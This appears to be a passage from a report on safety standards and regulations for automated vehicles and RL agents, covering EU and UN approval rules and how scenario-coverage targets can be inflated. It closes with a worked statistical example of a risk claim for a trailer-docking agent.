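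ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, a test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. A run without an expected result would therefore not count as a test case, even if it reached a new cell. The standard also describes how to evaluate test cases by the frequency, criticality and complexity of their scenarios, and by their coverage of requirements and of the operational domain.

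The American standard UL 4600, for autonomous products in general, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of pass/fail tests to the developer.

Guidance for machine learning addresses coverage earlier, when developers collect training data. AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, sets out a safety argument for each stage of development. Under AMLAS, developers justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes *complete* data, which sufficiently cover the whole design domain, from *representative* data, which have a distribution similar to that of real use. A test set with one test in every cell can be complete but far from representative.

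AMLAS-RL adapts the York method to reinforcement learning. An RL agent produces much of its training data through its own actions, so developers can't check a finished data set before training begins. Instead, they have to check which starting situations the simulator offers and which of them the agent experienced.

### The European Union's rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. The original text, since amended, lists a minimum set of scenarios that manufacturers must use where they are relevant to the design domain. Manufacturers must generate further scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", but the rules for generating them do not set a coverage percentage.

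Some of the minimum scenarios define a whole range of situations in which the vehicle must avoid a collision. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the delay before braking and $\tau$ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle with seated and belted passengers, the regulation assumes 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. The limit is then 0.94 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

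The formula sets a precise boundary for a cell, but a catalogue that stopped at that boundary could miss avoidable crashes. In the Cruise collision, which happened outside the EU, the pedestrian entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. That is less than the 0.94-second limit for the robotaxi's speed, but the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking immediately. The regulation has a separate rule for pedestrians who cross in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Under the regulation, the parameters of critical scenarios also shouldn't be limited to values already found in databases.

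The final test is whether the vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The regulation suggests one possible limit, $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, and lets manufacturers justify others. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets that limit, using driving data alone, would take 30 million hours without a death.

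Manufacturers can also use scenario tests to estimate risk. Ciuffo and colleagues describe weighting simulated results by how often each scenario occurs, much like the cell-by-cell estimates for neural networks. They also describe a method that doesn't need a catalogue of scenarios. If a crash requires two independent errors, and each occurs once in 10,000 hours, the two coincide in about one hour in 100 million. If heavy rain causes both errors together once in a million hours, the real rate is about a hundred times higher, so this method requires evidence that the errors are independent.

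The regulation also requires the vehicle to record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, and to include the software version in each record. Investigators can then identify which agent was driving and link a failure on the road to the tests of that version.

### The United Nations' rules

The UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety processes, conduct credible tests, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules rely on a safety case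 rather than prescribing a single performance figure.

The package has two parts, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation provisionally numbered 185. The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries involved six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

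Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's passages on coverage. Manufacturers must explain how their scenarios give "reasonable coverage" of the design domain and its boundaries, and must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide this. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and some of its commentary goes further than the passages it quotes. For example, it tells developers that miles driven are not evidence, a claim that isn't in those passages.

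The manufacturer therefore proposes both the measure and the target, and a great deal depends on how assessors interpret "reasonable". Their guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a revised version for September. Several proposals from April show what was under discussion:

- The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would have assessors judge coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules. It acknowledges that none of the four is enough alone.
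- SAE's *ADS* (2026), from an engineering association, would let assessors name scenarios that are missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests.
- A separate European Commission proposal concerns tests of how a vehicle responds when it can no longer drive normally. Manufacturers would be encouraged to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but the revised text drops a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

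Dropping that reference could weaken the evidence. A manufacturer might justify 50 tests by their variety without mentioning that passing 50 random tests would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

### The case for measuring coverage

In DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), the French transport ministry argues for coverage by distinguishing two uses of scenarios. One is to estimate the overall level of safety from the probability of each scenario. The other is to make sure that designers haven't forgotten a rare but severe situation, even if nobody can give its probability. To find such situations, the ministry suggests combining traffic hazards with poor visibility and technical malfunctions.

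Random testing is very inefficient at finding these combinations. If three conditions each occur independently in one trip in 100, all three coincide in one trip in a million. A tester would need about 3 million random trips for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once, but could run it immediately if it were on a list. If the agent fails, the developers learn something important, however rare the situation is.

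Drawing up the list can also expose missing requirements, because someone has to decide what the vehicle should do in each cell. For example, one of the illustrative tables in the EU regulation lists objects that a vehicle may encounter, including animals, debris and shopping carts. The next table gives suitable responses to various events, but none for those three objects. A team that compared the tables would notice this gap before running any tests.

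A written list also makes gaps easier for outsiders to find. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend keeping every generated scenario in the later risk analysis, even if the analysts label it "implausible" or "not serious". A reviewer can then challenge the label. If the analysts had deleted the scenario without recording it, the reviewer would have to think of it independently.

These benefits come from searching for omissions, and the defenders acknowledge its limits. The French ministry says its document is not a way to demonstrate a quantified level of safety. Ciuffo and colleagues call scenario generation a first step, after which analysts normally estimate how often each scenario occurs and how severe it is.

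### When coverage becomes a target

If approval depends on reaching a coverage target, developers have a reason to change the cells. Suppose a partition has 200 cells, the tester has tested 190 of them, and the target is 98%. The ten missing cells are difficult to simulate. The team can reach the target in several ways:

| Action | New coverage | Missing situations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Test six of the missing cells | 196 of 200 (98%) | 6 |
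| Merge each missing cell with a tested neighbour | 190 of 190 (100%) | 0 |
| Split easy cells to create 300 more, and test them all | 490 of 500 (98%) | 0 |
| Declare seven missing cells unforeseeable | 190 of 193 (98.4%) | 0 |

Only the first action adds evidence about the missing situations, yet merging the cells gives the highest score. The other changes need not be dishonest, since two cells may really be equivalent, a broad cell may need splitting, and some combinations may be impossible. The team may believe its own reasons, which makes the problem harder to detect.

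Weighting each cell by its share of use prevents developers from inflating coverage by splitting easy cells, because the new cells share the original cell's weight. It doesn't prevent them from inflating it by merging cells, since a merged cell counts as fully tested. Weighting also gives developers little reason to test a rare emergency, because its cell has little weight.

A better protection is to fix the cells before testing and record the reason for every later change. Developers can then report coverage for both the original and the current partition, so that a reviewer can see how much of the improvement came from new tests. Assessors can choose some of the tests themselves, as SAE proposes. Testing only one convenient point in each cell is then riskier, because the manufacturer won't know which parts of a cell the assessors will try.

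A coverage target can lower the quality of the tests even if the cells stay fixed, as Gay and colleagues found for automatically generated software tests. An RL team could have the same problem if it chose the easiest starting state in every cell.

### Rewriting a weak claim

Suppose developers divide the possible starting situations for a trailer-docking RL agent into 500 cells, test 490 of them, and report "98% of scenarios covered, no failures." A reader can't tell from this whether they ran 490 tests or a million, how often situations in the ten untested cells occur, or whether they created most of the cells by splitting easy ones.

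A defensible claim needs more facts. In this invented example, they are:

- **Use:** the agent is version 4.2, and it works in one yard in daylight.
- **Cells:** the developers fixed all 500 before testing.
- **Real situations:** they took an independent random sample of 30,000 dockings by human drivers. Of these, 84 began in one of the ten untested cells and 6 fitted no cell at all.
- **Tests:** they ran 60,000 simulated dockings, drawn at random from the 490 tested cells in proportion to real use. None ended in a collision.
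- **Simulator:** on a test track, the simulated and real positions of the truck differed by less than 20 centimetres. The developers counted any simulated run that came that close to an obstacle as a collision.

If the simulator's error stays below 20 centimetres, the risk has two parts:

$$P(\text{collision})\le P(\text{start outside the tested cells})+P(\text{collision}\mid\text{start in a tested cell}).$$

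The developers calculate each limit with 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Since 90 of the 30,000 real dockings began outside the tested cells, the first limit is 0.37%. The 60,000 passes give a second limit of 0.006%. Added together, the limits put the collision rate at no more than about one in 270 dockings. The developers have to count every untested situation as a collision because they have no evidence about those situations, although the agent may handle them perfectly.

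Running more tests in the same 490 cells would barely improve this result. Suppose the developers build simulations for the ten missing cells, draw a new set of 60,000 tests from all 500 cells, and again see no collision. Only the 6 real dockings that fitted no cell then remain outside the tests, so the first limit falls to 0.044% and the total to 0.05%, or one docking in 2,000. Covering the last 2% of the cells makes the claim more than seven times stronger, because the developers knew how often those cells occur and tested them in proportion.

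They can now write:

> Version 4.2 of the docking agent, used in this yard in daylight, will collide in at most one docking in 2,000 (95% confidence). This assumes that starting situations remain as frequent as in our recordings, that the simulator's position error stays below 20 centimetres, and that the agent and its sensors do not change.

The operator can monitor whether each assumption still holds. If drivers start leaving trailers in a different part of the yard, for example, the recorded frequencies no longer apply and the developers have to recalculate the limit.

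The claim still doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable. At the stated limit, a yard with 100 dockings a day would have a collision every 20 days on average. That might be tolerable if the truck only bumps a loading dock at walking pace, but not if it injures a worker. The safety case therefore needs a separate, much lower limit for collisions with people.
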